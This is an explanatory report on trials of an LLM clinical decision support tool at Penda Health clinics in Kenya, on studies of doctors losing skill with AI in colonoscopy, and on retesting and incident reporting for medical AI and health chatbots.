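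By these figures, the raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

The raters often disagreed about whether a note contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, not create one. A more serious limitation is that the raters read the notes without seeing the patients. The tool asked for fuller notes, and by the end its users wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

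Korom and colleagues also had LLMs rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that notes written under an LLM's supervision may simply score better with another LLM. A hospital that automates its reviews should still have people check a sample.

Patients' reports differed little between the two groups. Among those who answered a call eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Clinicians with the tool spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it.

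### What rollout support achieved

In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the shadow group. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved warnings and their rank among their peers. The AI Consult group's rate fell to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at about 40%.

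Treatment errors were also less common with the tool, by only 4% in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 13% afterwards. Coaching probably explains part of the gain, but Penda had also spent that month fixing slow responses and adjusting the warnings, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effect of these changes.

Ranking clinicians in this way is risky because the rate of resolved warnings measures how often they accept the system's advice. The physicians found errors in 46% of diagnoses left with a red warning, compared with 21% of those marked green. Red warnings were therefore worth checking, but more than half of the diagnoses left with one contained no significant error by the physicians' standard. A clinician who tried to clear every warning would change many acceptable diagnoses. Judging clinicians on whether experts agreed with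 their decisions would be fairer, though it takes much longer.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths. In one, the patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the shadow group. AI Consult had logged several red warnings that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. In the other, the patient was an infant with low blood oxygen. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged a warning, so it could not tell whether anyone had read the recommendation.

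Penda's reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new danger. That is reassuring, but such reports depend on staff noticing that something went wrong.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial whose main measure was patient outcomes. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers assigned clinicians at random, so each patient's group depended on who treated them. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics enrolled 9,691 patients. Penda added no new incentives to use the tool.

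The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, they found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference between the groups probably changed direction because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

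Neither comparison establishes a difference. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest benefit. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

An expert panel again rated the AI group's notes as better, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. The difference may have had little effect on outcomes because nearly all the patients avoided treatment failure anyway. A hospital should not therefore assume that fewer errors in its notes mean healthier patients.

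The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and another 57% partly, so a supplier could report an acceptance rate of either 20% or 77%. The panel's most worrying finding was that only 28% of the clinicians' responses were justified, which neither acceptance rate would show.

### Loss of skill

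Doctors who use AI regularly may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish centres that had started using such a system for some patients. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4%, according to Sánchez.

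Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the heavier workload may explain the fall in the detection rate. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in every centre, though by very different amounts. Doctors found cancer in six of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and eight of 648 afterwards, too few cases to show whether they missed more cancers.

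A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
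| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The rise while using AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. Adjusted for differences between individual doctors, their rate after AI was about the same as before.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial could also have missed a small lasting loss, especially since three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish pattern is more relevant to hospitals, because doctors who normally use AI have to manage without it whenever the system fails.

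In colonoscopy, the doctor's task is mostly to notice something on a screen, so neither result necessarily applies to diagnostic reasoning with LLMs. Penda's data may show the opposite effect. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, but hardly changed in the shadow group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign of learning. It might also mean that clinicians had learned what to write in a note to avoid a red signal, and nobody tested them without the tool.

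A proper test would randomly give some doctors regular access to an LLM for, say, six months. All the doctors would diagnose new cases without AI at the start, at the end and again two months after access ended. The last test would show whether any loss of skill was temporary, and the group without an LLM would show how much doctors change through ordinary experience. Some cases should use actors as patients, because doctors who rely on an LLM may lose the habit of asking the right questions. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial would need about 140 doctors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss.

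A hospital can track the accuracy of the judgements that its doctors record before they see the system's advice. A fall in accuracy could be a sign that doctors are losing skill, but it wouldn't prove it, since doctors who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first judgement.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the model, instructions and users that were tested. AI Consult can run on almost any LLM, so Penda can easily switch to a better one, but the error rates measured with GPT-4o may then no longer apply.

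An update can make the system more accurate without improving the decisions doctors make with it. In the earlier worked example, the doctor is right in 80% of cases alone, the system is right in 90%, and together they reach 91.0%. Suppose an update halves the system's errors, but the remaining ones are so plausible that *r*, the share of right answers the doctor keeps when the system is wrong, falls from 80% to 40%. If nothing else changes, their joint accuracy is 90.9%, so patients would be no better off even though the supplier could truthfully advertise half as many errors.

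New users and patients cause different problems. In Kenya, GPT-4o read the abbreviation "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is expected at Nairobi's altitude. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

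Small changes to the wording of the system's instructions can also change how often clinicians get interrupted. Penda set the threshold for red warnings mainly through examples in those instructions, and early versions produced too many warnings about missing details in the patient's history.

A hospital could agree on responses like these in advance:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Rerun a fixed set of cases, including dangerous ones, then use shadow mode before release |
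| New group of users or patients | Review a sample of their cases and repeat the wrong-advice trial with the new users |
| New wording or layout | Test users' decisions with both right and wrong advice |
| More serious errors than expected | Review more cases immediately and warn users |
| A dangerous error that could recur and that users cannot easily spot | Switch off the affected function until a retest shows that the fix works |

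"More than expected" needs a number. Suppose experts review 50 accepted answers a week and normally find a serious error in 2% of them, or one a week. They would find four or more by chance in only about one week a year, so four is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate rose to 8%, they would reach that trigger in more than half of weeks and would probably notice the change within two weeks.

A warning is enough only if users can act on it. Clinicians can avoid an abbreviation that the system misreads, but telling patients that a chatbot sometimes misses lung clots doesn't help them recognise when it has missed one. If the hospital withdraws the system, patients lose its good advice too, so before an update the hospital should make sure that it can go back to the previous version.

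### Reporting incidents

Makers of regulated medical devices must report serious harm. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have ten working days to report, and must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The EU generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if there is a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer then investigates, and may have to correct or recall the device.

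This process works best when a device visibly fails. A doctor misled by a fluent answer may regard the mistake as her own and never mention the software. Whenever hospitals investigate a serious diagnostic error, they should therefore check whether the clinician or the patient had consulted an AI system.

Some clinical tools fall outside device rules. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was beyond its remit, so the trial relied on its own safety board and Penda relied on its internal reports. In their review of the 2024 visits, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and clinics will take on continuous monitoring unless a regulator requires it.

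The gap is wider for consumer chatbots. If a chatbot is not regulated as a device, its developer has no duty under device law to report that a user came to harm. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to someone's health. But a developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and it seldom learns what happened to the patient after the conversation. The hospital that treats the patient does not see the conversation.

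This omission is serious because so many people use these systems. By OpenAI's count, 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If the advice seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be 300 people a week, spread over so many hospitals that few doctors would see a second case.

An independent body could collect such cases if emergency departments asked patients whether they had used a chatbot and patients could submit the conversation, with the model version attached. Patients would have to consent, because health conversations are very private. The reports would leave out everyone whom a chatbot had sent to hospital in time, so they could not show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They could still show that several people with the same symptoms had received the same false reassurance, which the developer could then test for and correct.
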